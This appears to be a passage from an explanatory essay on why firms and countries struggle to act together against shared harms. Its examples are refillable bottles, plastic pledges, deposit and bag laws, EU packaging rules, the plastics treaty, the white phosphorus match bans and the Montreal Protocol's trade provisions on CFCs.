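Refilling suited small local plants because glass is heavy and the bottler had to bring each empty bottle back. Cans and thin throwaway bottles were lighter and didn't have to be returned, so one plant could supply a much larger area, and large plants made drinks more cheaply. *Beverage Container Deposit Legislation* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes these savings and adds that cans were faster to fill. The United States had 750 breweries in 1935 and 96 in 1978. Over roughly the same period, the number of soft-drink plants fell from more than 6,000 to under 2,500.

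According to Elmore, whom *Curbside Recycling and the Beverage Industry* quotes, the large brewers were the first to adopt one-way containers. Many small breweries had collapsed during Prohibition, and one-way containers gave the survivors a cheap way into the markets those breweries had left. Pepsi-Cola started selling soft drinks in steel cans in 1953, and Coca-Cola followed in 1955. One-way containers also let Coca-Cola keep profits that had previously gone to local bottlers, a motive that had little to do with its rivals.

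Competition also encouraged the move to throwaway bottles. *America’s Experience with Refillable Beverage Containers*, published by the recycling campaign group GRRN, reports that Coca-Cola and Pepsi were losing sales to supermarkets' own brands and won them back by promoting throwaway glass bottles. Many local bottlers that depended on refilling went out of business. That suggests the competitive pressure was real, but better roads and national television advertising also favoured large companies, so it is hard to tell how many bottlers failed because they refilled.

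Throwaway containers were cheap for bottlers partly because others disposed of the empties. According to Environment, Law, and History (2014), the American Soft Drink Journal acknowledged that one-way bottles and cans had created "disposal problems" for towns. A month earlier, the same journal had urged lawmakers to target "litterbugs" rather than containers. Drinks and can companies had founded an anti-litter group with much the same message, Keep America Beautiful, in the 1950s.

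When states began to consider compulsory deposits, the industry promoted publicly funded recycling as the alternative and argued that deposits would take valuable aluminium cans out of the recycling bins. The number of kerbside recycling programmes rose from about 600 in 1989 to more than 4,000 in 1992. Only Hawaii passed a new deposit law after 1986. In *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000*, Elmore (2012) calls kerbside recycling "in many ways" a polluter-sponsored initiative. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club also supported it. By the mid-2000s Americans were recycling perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of their cans and plastic bottles.

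### What customers gained

Drinks companies have always said that customers wanted throwaway containers, and Elmore accepts that this is partly true. People with cars and jobs had less patience for carrying empties back to a shop. Plastic, which Coca-Cola adopted on a large scale from 1978, is also much lighter than glass and doesn't shatter, and it keeps food fresh. Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) calculated in *To Wrap or to Not Wrap Cucumbers?* that one wasted cucumber does as much environmental damage as 93 of the plastic sleeves that protect cucumbers on the way to the shop.

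Reuse is not always better for the environment. A refillable bottle takes more material and energy to make than a throwaway one, so refillable bottles save resources only if enough people return them.

Much of the switch was therefore ordinary competition, and customers got drinks that were cheaper or easier to carry. But prices left out the costs of litter, landfill and pollution, so throwaway containers looked cheaper than they were. If companies had to pay those costs, plastic might still be the best wrapping for cucumbers, but less cola might be sold in plastic bottles.

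### Why one brand cannot easily go back

How long a refillable bottle lasts depends mainly on the share of bottles, $r$, that come back each time:

$$\text{average number of trips} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

At a return rate of 96 per cent a bottle makes 25 trips. At 80 per cent it makes five, and at 50 per cent only two. If the bottle costs 15 cents to make, its cost per drink is 0.6 cents at a 96 per cent return rate, 3 cents at 80 per cent and 7.5 cents at 50 per cent, before washing and transport.

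Return rates tend to fall as refilling becomes rarer. Shops that sell few refillable bottles have little reason to take them back, which makes returning them more trouble. Customers then return fewer, and bottlers offer fewer. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a self-reinforcing system and expected it to continue until refillable bottles disappeared. In 1970 the brewer Anheuser-Busch cited a drop from 50 trips per bottle to 20 as evidence that customers had lost interest, without mentioning that refillable bottles had also become harder to find.

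A brand that returned to refilling today would have to pay for its own collection points, lorries and washing plant, and spread the cost over few bottles. If the bottle had a distinctive shape, it would also have to go back to that brand's own factory, however far away. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes reuse and recycling, estimated the size of these effects in *Unlocking a reuse revolution* (2023), using data from France.

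Resource's *Halfway there* (2025) compares scenarios for returnable packaging. In the least ambitious, returnable packaging has about 2 per cent of the market, each company uses its own design, and customers return 80 per cent of it. In the most ambitious, it has about 40 per cent of the market, companies share designs and washing plants, and customers return 95 per cent. For drinks, returnable packaging would cost 35 per cent more than single-use packaging in the first scenario and 21 per cent less in the second.

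These are modelled costs, and the foundation describes the large scheme as bold, though it says the most advanced drinks systems, such as Germany's, come close. If the estimates are even roughly right, refilling resembles the hockey players' choice about helmets more than a strict prisoner's dilemma. Single-use packaging is cheaper when nearly everyone else uses it, but refilling becomes cheaper once enough competitors refill, so the hard part is getting companies to switch together. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the same difficulty in the period before a deposit law takes effect, since each company would gain by adapting later than its competitors, and all might wait until the last minute.

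### The Global Commitment

The largest attempt to get companies to act together voluntarily began in 2018, when the Ellen MacArthur Foundation and the UN Environment Programme launched the Global Commitment. Companies that account for about 20 per cent of the world's plastic packaging set targets for 2025 and agreed to publish their progress each year. They promised to use less virgin plastic (plastic made from new raw materials), use more recycled plastic, and make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable.

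The table gives the results for brands and retailers. The first two rows show 2024 figures from Resource and Packaging Dive (2025). The other rows and the average targets come from the Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *The Global Commitment 2024 Progress Report* (2024), which covers 2023.

| | Signatories | Whole market | Signatories' 2025 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin plastic, change since 2018 | −6% | +13% | −18% |
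| Recycled share of plastic packaging | 15.9% | 4.2% | 26% |
| Reusable, recyclable or compostable share | about 70% | no comparable data | 100% |
| Reuse, change since 2018 | roughly flat | roughly flat | increase |

The signatories clearly did better than other companies, but a year before the deadline they had made only a third of the promised cut in virgin plastic. Between 2018 and 2023, their total plastic packaging rose from 12.2 million tonnes to 13 million. Their use of virgin plastic fell from 11.6 million tonnes to 11.2 million only because they tripled their use of recycled plastic.

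The foundation credits signatories with avoiding 14 million tonnes of virgin plastic since 2018. Most of that figure comes from comparing their use with what it would have been had they followed the rest of the market. This comparison does not fairly measure the programme's effect, because companies chose whether to join, and those already planning to use more recycled plastic had more reason to sign. Surfers Against Sewage's *The Ellen MacArthur Foundation 2025 Progress Report Explained* notes that the companies report their own figures.

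Results also varied widely between companies. Recycling Today reported that Unilever cut its use of virgin plastic by 23 per cent, short of its 50 per cent target, while Coca-Cola's use rose by 10 per cent. SC Johnson, which makes household cleaners, cut its use by a third and met its targets a year early. None of them faced a penalty for missing a target. Some have moved the deadline for recyclable packaging from 2025 to 2030, much as chicken companies rewrote their antibiotic pledges.

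Reuse made the least progress. The reusable share of signatories' plastic packaging fell from 1.5 per cent in 2019 to 1.2 per cent in 2021, according to the Food Packaging Forum. This fits the cost estimates for France. A company can buy recycled plastic on its own, though it may have to pay more, while a return system needs many companies to take part at once.

The Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *2030 Plastics Agenda for Business* (2025) lists three barriers that "no company can overcome alone": expanding reuse, dealing with flexible packaging such as sachets and wrappers, and building systems to collect and recycle waste. The foundation also considers government policy essential to move the 80 per cent of the market outside its pledge programme. It isn't neutral, since it campaigns for binding rules, but it also runs the programme and so has reason to present pledges in a good light.

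It also complains that companies that published their figures faced the closest scrutiny, while large companies that never signed stayed mostly out of view. A cautious company may prefer to publish nothing if that spares it criticism for disappointing figures.

SC Johnson's chairman, Fisk Johnson, says voluntary action "can only go so far" and wants a national law that makes companies pay for recycling. As in the ten-firm model, a company that has kept a costly standard wants a rule that binds its competitors too.

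### Deposits on bottles and cans

Oregon passed the first American deposit law in 1971. Richard Chambers, a hiker tired of carrying other people's rubbish home, had suggested the idea to his state representative three years earlier. From October 1972 customers paid a refundable deposit of five cents on each bottle or can of beer or fizzy drink. The deposit was only two cents on standard bottles that any bottler could refill, which gave companies a reason to share designs. The law also banned cans with detachable ring-pulls.

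Under a deposit law, a person who leaves a bottle behind loses five cents, and anyone who picks it up can claim the money. This works without anyone catching the litterer, whereas most other litter laws depend on a witness or an inspector.

Oregon highway officials surveyed thirty one-mile stretches of road before the state's deposit law and about a year after it took effect. Litter from drinks containers fell by 83 per cent and litter of all kinds by 39 per cent. Vermont, which passed a similar law soon afterwards, recorded a 76 per cent fall in container litter. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that neither state had good figures from before its law. But another survey found about 7 containers per mile each week in Oregon and 13 in neighbouring Washington, which had a strong anti-litter law but no deposits. It is fairly clear that deposits reduced litter, though the size of the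 reduction is uncertain.

The industry had predicted lost jobs and lower sales. *Oregon's Bottle Bill*, a student history paper (Bacon, 2005), cites a 1977 study that found 350 fewer production jobs but 715 more driving and warehouse jobs. Beer sales grew by about 19 per cent in both Oregon and Washington between 1970 and 1974. Oregon therefore seems to have lost little by acting first.

Twenty-eight states had considered similar bills by the summer of 1973, but by March 1974 only Vermont had joined Oregon in passing one. The industry was still fighting deposits in 2014, when the American Beverage Association spent $5 million to defeat a proposal to extend the Massachusetts deposit law to water and juice, according to EESI's *Bottle Bills and Curbside Collection*. A state's law also applies only within its borders, so many people in Vermont could avoid the deposit by shopping in a neighboring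 state.

A fixed deposit becomes less effective as inflation erodes its value. Oregon set its deposit at five cents in 1971, equivalent to about 30 cents in 2017, when the state raised it to ten. The share of containers returned had dropped to about 64 per cent in 2016 and was above 80 per cent by 2018.

The law revived refilling only temporarily. Two months after it took effect, 99.5 per cent of the drinks it covered came in refillable containers, partly because of the ban on ring-pulls. Cans returned once manufacturers redesigned the opening. A deposit encourages customers to return containers, but bottlers can melt them down instead of refilling them. In 2018 Oregon used its deposit system to introduce a statewide refillable beer bottle, with a handful of breweries taking part.

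### Charges and bans on shopping bags

Shops faced a smaller version of the same race over free shopping bags. A shop that charged for bags while its neighbours gave them away might annoy and lose customers. In March 2002 Ireland removed that risk by requiring all shops to charge 15 cents for each plastic bag and pass the money to the government.

Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007), in *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?*, report that plastic bag use in Ireland fell by more than 90 per cent after the charge, from an estimated 328 bags per person a year to 21. Plastic bags fell from about 5 per cent of Irish litter to 0.22 per cent by 2004. The charge was more than six times what people had said they were willing to pay for a bag. Shops saved the cost of giving bags away, which may explain why they did little to resist it. By 2006 use had risen again to about 30 bags per person, and the government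 raised the charge to 22 cents the next year.

The Irish estimate compares Ireland before and after the levy, without a control group, but such a large and sudden drop is hard to explain by anything other than the levy. The estimate does not measure what people used in place of free shopping bags, which many had been using as bin liners.

Rebecca Taylor's *Bag Leakage* (2019) measured leakage from bans on thin plastic bags in California, meaning the shift to plastic products that the bans did not cover. Cities and counties introduced the bans at different times, so Taylor used shops' sales records to compare places that had a ban with places that did not yet have one. The bans removed about 40 million pounds of plastic shopping bags a year, but people bought an extra 12 million pounds of plastic in bin bags, which cancelled about 30 per cent of the saving. Sales of small bin bags more than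 doubled.

California's statewide ban had a worse gap. It let shops sell thicker plastic bags that counted as reusable, and many customers threw these away after one trip. By weight, Californians were discarding more plastic bags in 2021 than in 2014, before the ban took effect. The state has since closed the loophole, effective January 2026.

Using less plastic and littering less are different aims, and a policy can do better on one than the other. A bin bag usually ends up in a landfill, while a thin shopping bag can easily blow into a river. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic Bag Bans and Fees Reduce Harmful Bag Litter on Shorelines*, used volunteers' records of more than 45,000 American shoreline clean-ups between 2016 and 2023. Once a ban or charge took effect, bags made up a 25 to 47 per cent smaller share of the litter than in places without one.

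In the same study, bags were becoming more common in shoreline litter overall, so the policies slowed the increase but did not stop it. Charges may have worked better than bans, although the evidence for that is weaker. Bans that let shops keep using thicker bags had the least effect.

### Making producers pay for the waste

Extended producer responsibility covers a wider range of packaging than deposits and bag charges, which each apply to one kind of item. It makes producers pay for the collection and treatment of their products once they become waste. A company usually reports how many tonnes of each material it sells and pays a fee per tonne to an organisation that funds collection and sorting. Resource counts 113 jurisdictions with such laws in 2025, up from 61 in 2021.

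The fee moves the cost from taxpayers to producers, but a flat fee does little to improve design. If the fee per tonne is the same for all plastic, a company that switches to an easily recycled tray pays the same rate as a competitor whose tray nobody can recycle. Everyone who pays into the scheme shares the saving from the better design. Some countries therefore charge more for packaging that is harder to recycle.

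Britain's fee for household plastic packaging in 2025–26 was £423 a tonne, or about 0.85 pence for a 20-gram tray. The surcharge for the least recyclable packaging is due to rise from 20 per cent in 2026–27 to 100 per cent in 2028–29. At the 2025–26 rate, a 100 per cent surcharge would add less than a penny to each tray. Few shoppers would notice, but a company that sells 100 million trays would pay nearly £850,000 more a year, which may be enough to justify a new design.

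There is more evidence that these laws fund recycling than that they change packaging. Germany made producers responsible for packaging waste in 1991, and packaging use per person fell by about 13 per cent by 1998. It is unclear how much of that drop the law caused, and Germany's total packaging waste later rose above its 1991 level. *Modulated Fees for Extended Producer Responsibility Schemes*, an OECD working paper by Laubinger, Brown and colleagues (2021), found little evidence yet on whether fees that vary by design lead companies to change their packaging.

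### The European Union's packaging regulation

The EU has combined most of these tools in one regulation, which has applied since 12 August 2026. It requires nearly all packaging to be recyclable by 2030 and sets minimum shares of recycled plastic, such as 30 per cent for single-use drinks bottles. Producers' fees will vary with how recyclable their packaging is. By 2029 member states must collect 90 per cent of single-use plastic bottles and metal cans each year, and most will need a deposit system to do it. From 2030 the regulation also bans some items, including miniature hotel shampoo bottles.

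Drinks sellers must offer at least 10 per cent of their products in reusable packaging by 2030, with exemptions for some drinks and small firms. This could solve part of the problem that made reuse fail under the Global Commitment, because competitors must start at the same time. But 10 per cent is well below the 40 per cent at which the French estimates show a saving, and the regulation does not require companies to use a common bottle.

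Member states must also reduce packaging waste per person by 5 per cent from its 2018 level by 2030, and by 15 per cent by 2040. A recycling target alone would let companies sell more packaging overall, as the Global Commitment's signatories did between 2018 and 2023.

The rules cover everything sold in the EU, wherever it was made, so a manufacturer cannot escape them by moving its factory abroad, though it can still sell the old packaging in other countries. The most important requirements have not yet taken effect, and nobody will be able to measure their results for several years.

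### The plastics treaty and the need for consensus

In March 2022 the world's governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. They missed that date, and another round in Geneva ended without agreement in August 2025. Talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

The main dispute over the global plastics treaty is whether it should address production. About 100 countries want it to, because waste collection may never catch up if output keeps growing. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose limits on production and want the treaty to deal with waste instead. Both produce large amounts of oil and gas, the raw materials for most plastic, so they would bear much of the cost of a cap. More than 300 businesses and other organisations, including Nestlé and Unilever, have joined a coalition that supports binding global rules.

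Negotiators have never settled whether they may vote. The draft rules would allow a two-thirds majority to decide when all efforts at consensus fail, but several countries reject that provision. The talks have continued by consensus, so any determined country can block the text.

Under consensus, the treaty cannot require a larger production cut than the most reluctant country will accept, and if that country rejects any cut, the treaty will not contain one. With a two-thirds vote, the most reluctant third could no longer block a larger cut. A country that prefers no treaty to a cap also has little reason to compromise, since it gets what it wants if the talks fail. It loses nothing by delay, while the countries that want a treaty come under growing pressure to accept a weak one.

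A vote would not completely remove the difficulty, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. If the 100 or so countries capped their own production, factories elsewhere could make more plastic and export it to them. They would also need to restrict imports, as the ozone treaty's members did with countries outside it. Rules on what shops may sell are easier for a smaller group to adopt, because they apply to imports and local products alike.

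## Phosphorus matches and ozone-destroying gases, ended by treaties and trade rules

In the nineteenth century, most match factories used white phosphorus, a cheap poison that destroyed some of their workers' jaws. In the twentieth century, manufacturers of refrigerators, foam and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments have since ended both uses almost everywhere, in each case by signing a treaty that restricted trade as well as production. Manufacturers in a country that gave up the harmful product therefore did not have to compete at home with foreign firms that still used it.

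### The match that lit anywhere

White phosphorus ignites so easily that a match tipped with it lights on a wall or the sole of a boot. The workers who mixed the paste, dipped the sticks and packed the boxes breathed the fumes. Some developed a condition they called phossy jaw, in which the jawbone died. It disfigured people and killed perhaps one patient in five. The matches also poisoned some customers' children, who sucked the heads.

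A safer match had been on sale since the 1850s. Swedish manufacturers put red phosphorus, which is not poisonous, on the side of the box, and the match lit only when struck there. Many customers preferred a match that lit anywhere, so a factory that gave up white phosphorus could expect to lose some of them. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a factory in east London that used red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wages. Bryant and May, the largest British match company, bought it out after ten years. The high wages may have hurt the factory more than the safer phosphorus did, so its fate is weak evidence of how much business a factory would have lost by changing only the phosphorus.

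Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Switzerland followed in 1879, repealed its ban three years later after smuggling and illegal manufacture, and restored it in 1898. France acted in 1897. The French state had a monopoly on matches, so no domestic rival could undercut it.

In 1898 two French chemists, Sévène and Cahen, patented a match tipped with phosphorus sesquisulphide, which does not cause phossy jaw. The match lit on any rough surface, so customers no longer had to give up that convenience to avoid white phosphorus. Bryant and May bought the patent rights in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, and announced a year later that it would stop using white phosphorus. The company also had a reputation to repair. British Online Archives' *Aftermath* notes that people still called it "the Phossy Jaw firm" and that it was in the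 news in 1898 for under-reporting cases.

### The Berne Convention and the British ban

If a country bans white phosphorus only in its own factories, its shops can still sell foreign matches that contain it. Its manufacturers may lose sales, and the disease moves to workers abroad. In September 1906, seven governments signed a convention at Berne that dealt with this by banning the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Manufacturers in member countries could still lose customers in countries outside the convention, but that disadvantage shrank each time another country joined.

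The experts who drafted the terms in 1905 had wanted to wait for Japan, a large exporter of matches, but the seven countries went ahead without it. Britain's delegate abstained on the government's instructions. The Home Office had preferred to make match factories safer through special rules, including dental checks for workers.

Britain changed its position two years later. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908*, in the Irish Statute Book, banned factories from using white phosphorus in matches and banned imports of matches that contained it. Shops had until January 1911 to sell their stock. Before the Act, officials relied on companies to report sick workers, and a company that hid its cases might escape notice. Inspectors could now take samples of any material in a match factory, which made the law much easier to enforce because white phosphorus is much harder to hide from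 a chemist.

It is less clear how much the threat from imports mattered. What Lies Beneath Rattlechain Lagoon's *White phosphorus match ban*, a campaigner's blog post that reproduces a newspaper report from December 1908, puts British imports of white phosphorus matches in 1907 at about 4 million boxes. If that is right, Britain imported roughly one box a year for every ten people, and its manufacturers had less to fear than the argument for a treaty suggests. They may still have worried that imports would grow once they had switched.

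Ten countries had ratified the convention by the start of the First World War. In 1919 the International Labour Conference in Washington recommended that the rest join, and 13 more, including Japan, India and China, did so over the next few years, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). The safer match had been available for two decades by then, so some of these countries may have joined mainly because joining would do their manufacturers little harm.

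### An American tax and a surrendered patent

The United States never joined the convention. Congress doubted that it had the constitutional power to ban a product made and sold within a single state, but it could tax one. In April 1912 it passed a tax of two cents per hundred white phosphorus matches, effective from July 1913. That came to ten cents on a box of 500, enough to make them unsaleable. The act also banned imports and, later, exports, so American factories could not keep making the matches for foreign customers.

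*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the law to the investigations and lobbying of the American Association for Labor Legislation and to the studies of Alice Hamilton, a doctor who specialised in industrial disease. It also cites the availability of sesquisulphide. But the Diamond Match Company, which dominated the American market, had owned the US rights to that substitute for about a decade and kept making white phosphorus matches. The substitute cost more, so rivals could have undersold Diamond if it had switched.

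The patent was also the main obstacle to a law. If Congress had taxed white phosphorus while only Diamond could use the alternative, it would have given the company a monopoly. Smaller manufacturers objected, and so did congressmen who already distrusted the "match trust". Others thought factory safety was a matter for the states. President William Taft publicly asked Diamond to give up the patent, and in January 1911 it did.

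Diamond lost the chance of a monopoly but could now switch without being undersold. Both Diamond and its rivals had to pay for new materials and methods. In the ten-firm model, every firm gains equally from a rule that removes a shared harm, but a patent can make the same rule cheap for the patent's owner and ruinous for everyone else.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs do not burn, poison people or react with much else, so they were an excellent replacement for the dangerous gases in early refrigerators. They are also stable enough to survive for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it on and is free to start again:

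$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$
$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way. The damage is far worse over Antarctica each spring because a ring of winds traps very cold air. Clouds form in this air, and chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into more destructive forms. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so people get more skin cancer when there is less ozone.

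Scientists proposed this theory in 1974. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols in 1978, but other countries kept using them, and demand for refrigeration and foam kept growing. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where the layer had become much thinner. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it took effect in 1989.

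CFCs harm everyone, wherever they are released. A country that stops using them bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, like a farmer who gives up antibiotics.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had about ten years longer. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

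Panels of scientists, engineers and economists reported regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes were ready, which gave the members reasons to tighten the schedule. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a gas already on the treaty's list, and the change binds every member without further ratification. The members have usually reached consensus, but a reluctant country knows that the rest could outvote it. In the plastics talks, a reluctant country can block the text.

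The treaty also bars its members from trading CFCs with non-members or importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A chemical company therefore could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and exporting from there. The members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. They never needed this extension, which would have been much harder to enforce because testing the finished product cannot show whether CFCs were used.

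Developing countries had used few CFCs and done little of the damage, but they wanted cheap refrigerators. India planned to expand its production and at first refused to join, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. In 1990 the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones' costs of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest unspent from earlier years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

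The protocol left companies to choose their own substitutes. Rabe (2026) argues that this encouraged a worldwide search for better ones.

### Why joining paid once enough others had joined

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the trade ban turned protecting the ozone layer from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Once treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders, each country deciding whether to join does best by doing what most of the others do.

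Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of ten countries, including itself. A country that acts alone is 4 worse off. If all ten act, each gains 10, pays 5 and ends up 5 better off. But without a trade ban, each country is 4 better off staying out, whatever the others do.

Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If $z$ other countries have joined, a country that joins loses its trade with the $9 - z$ outsiders, while one that stays out loses its trade with the $z$ members. The gain from joining is therefore

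$$-4 - (9 - z) + z = 2z - 13$$

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

With the ban, a country is better off staying out if six others have joined, but better off joining if seven have. Seven members is therefore the tipping point. Each new member after that makes staying out less attractive for the rest, until all ten have joined. As with hockey helmets, the two stable outcomes are that everyone joins or that nobody does.

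Countries may never reach the tipping point, because a country that joins alone loses 13. A treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. In the example the right number is eight, because each member then has seven partners and none gains by leaving. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 countries to ratify it, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the gases.

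A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. In the example, when eight members ban trade with the other two, each member loses 2, so the outsiders might doubt that the members will carry out the threat. Barrett argues that leakage made the threat believable. If members had kept trading freely, CFC production would have moved to non-members and undermined the benefit of the members' own cuts, so the members had their own reasons to impose the ban.

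The same threat helped with members that broke the rules. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade. Barrett says the hints worked, although Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC plants. Barrett thinks the fund made the threat fairer, because without the fund the members would have been punishing poor countries for refusing to pay for a problem that rich ones had caused.

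Some evidence suggests that countries responded to one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite Wagner (2015), which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt because of the trade restriction. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of players could make free trade conditional on contributing to a shared benefit. In some groups a single player could impose this condition, while in others it took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players tried to use the condition more often when one of them could impose it, but the groups that had to vote were more likely to end up cooperating and did better overall.

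The experiment tests the logic more than what happened in 1987, because chemical companies were not lobbying the players. But it supports the view that a minimum number of members matters, as well as the penalty. Barrett (2016) has since summed up the lesson for climate talks as using the international system for coordination, which it is good at, rather than enforcement.

### DuPont changes its position

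The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful. For the next decade it said the evidence was too weak. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back this work in the early 1980s, when new American regulation seemed unlikely.

In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs, but it still opposed eliminating them. As late as 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, including the United States. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

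The science had clearly changed, and DuPont had promised to act on it. The company also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and many other firms could make them. The substitutes were harder to develop and would sell for more, which suited a company with a large research budget. Customers had no reason to pay the higher price while CFCs were legal, so DuPont could not sell many substitutes unless CFCs were restricted. If there were to be restrictions, the company preferred a treaty to an American law, because a treaty would also bind its European competitors.

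By 1988 all of these motives favoured a phase-out, so the timing of DuPont's decision does not show which of them mattered. Profit alone does not explain why DuPont opposed a full phase-out until that March, since it could have asked for one earlier. Its behaviour does show that an industry's resistance can weaken quickly once a rule looks likely and some firms expect to do well under it.

### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

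By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production, which meant that someone was making the gas illegally.

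Air samples from remote stations showed that emissions had risen but not who was responsible, the difficulty Schelling described with a polluted pond. Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to eastern China to record spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from there. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used these records and models of the wind to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

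Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile visited and telephoned Chinese foam manufacturers. Several said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. Small foam factories still had much the same incentive to use it as before the treaty.

The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal producers and expanded its own monitoring. In 2021 two groups of scientists reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The other members never had to restrict trade with China. Publicity and the government's wish to be seen to comply may have been enough, though nobody knows what the government would have done if the treaty had carried no penalty.

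The episode also exposed gaps in monitoring. The illegal emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone reported them, and scientists could not locate the source of the rest of the increase because large parts of the world have no suitable stations. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman point to a rise between 2017 and 2021 in emissions of HCFC-141b, a gas that many foam manufacturers had used in place of CFC-11.

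Members have not closed the gaps. At their meeting in November 2026 they discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them or on measures against illegal trade. The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

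### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Recovery takes much longer, because the gases already in the air last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The next full report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of 2026.

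The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air cold over a wide area. The hole covered 9.6 million square miles on average at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

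The protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals now looks like a mistake. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these gases would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that the emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

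The treaty has been more successful in limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies adopted to replace CFCs as the treaty phased them out. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they do warm the climate, so in 2016 the members agreed at Kigali to phase them down as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

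### Whether these were easy cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the ozone treaty succeeded largely because it served the interests of the United States. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion in 1985 dollars. They estimated the benefits to the country, mostly skin-cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries also complied.

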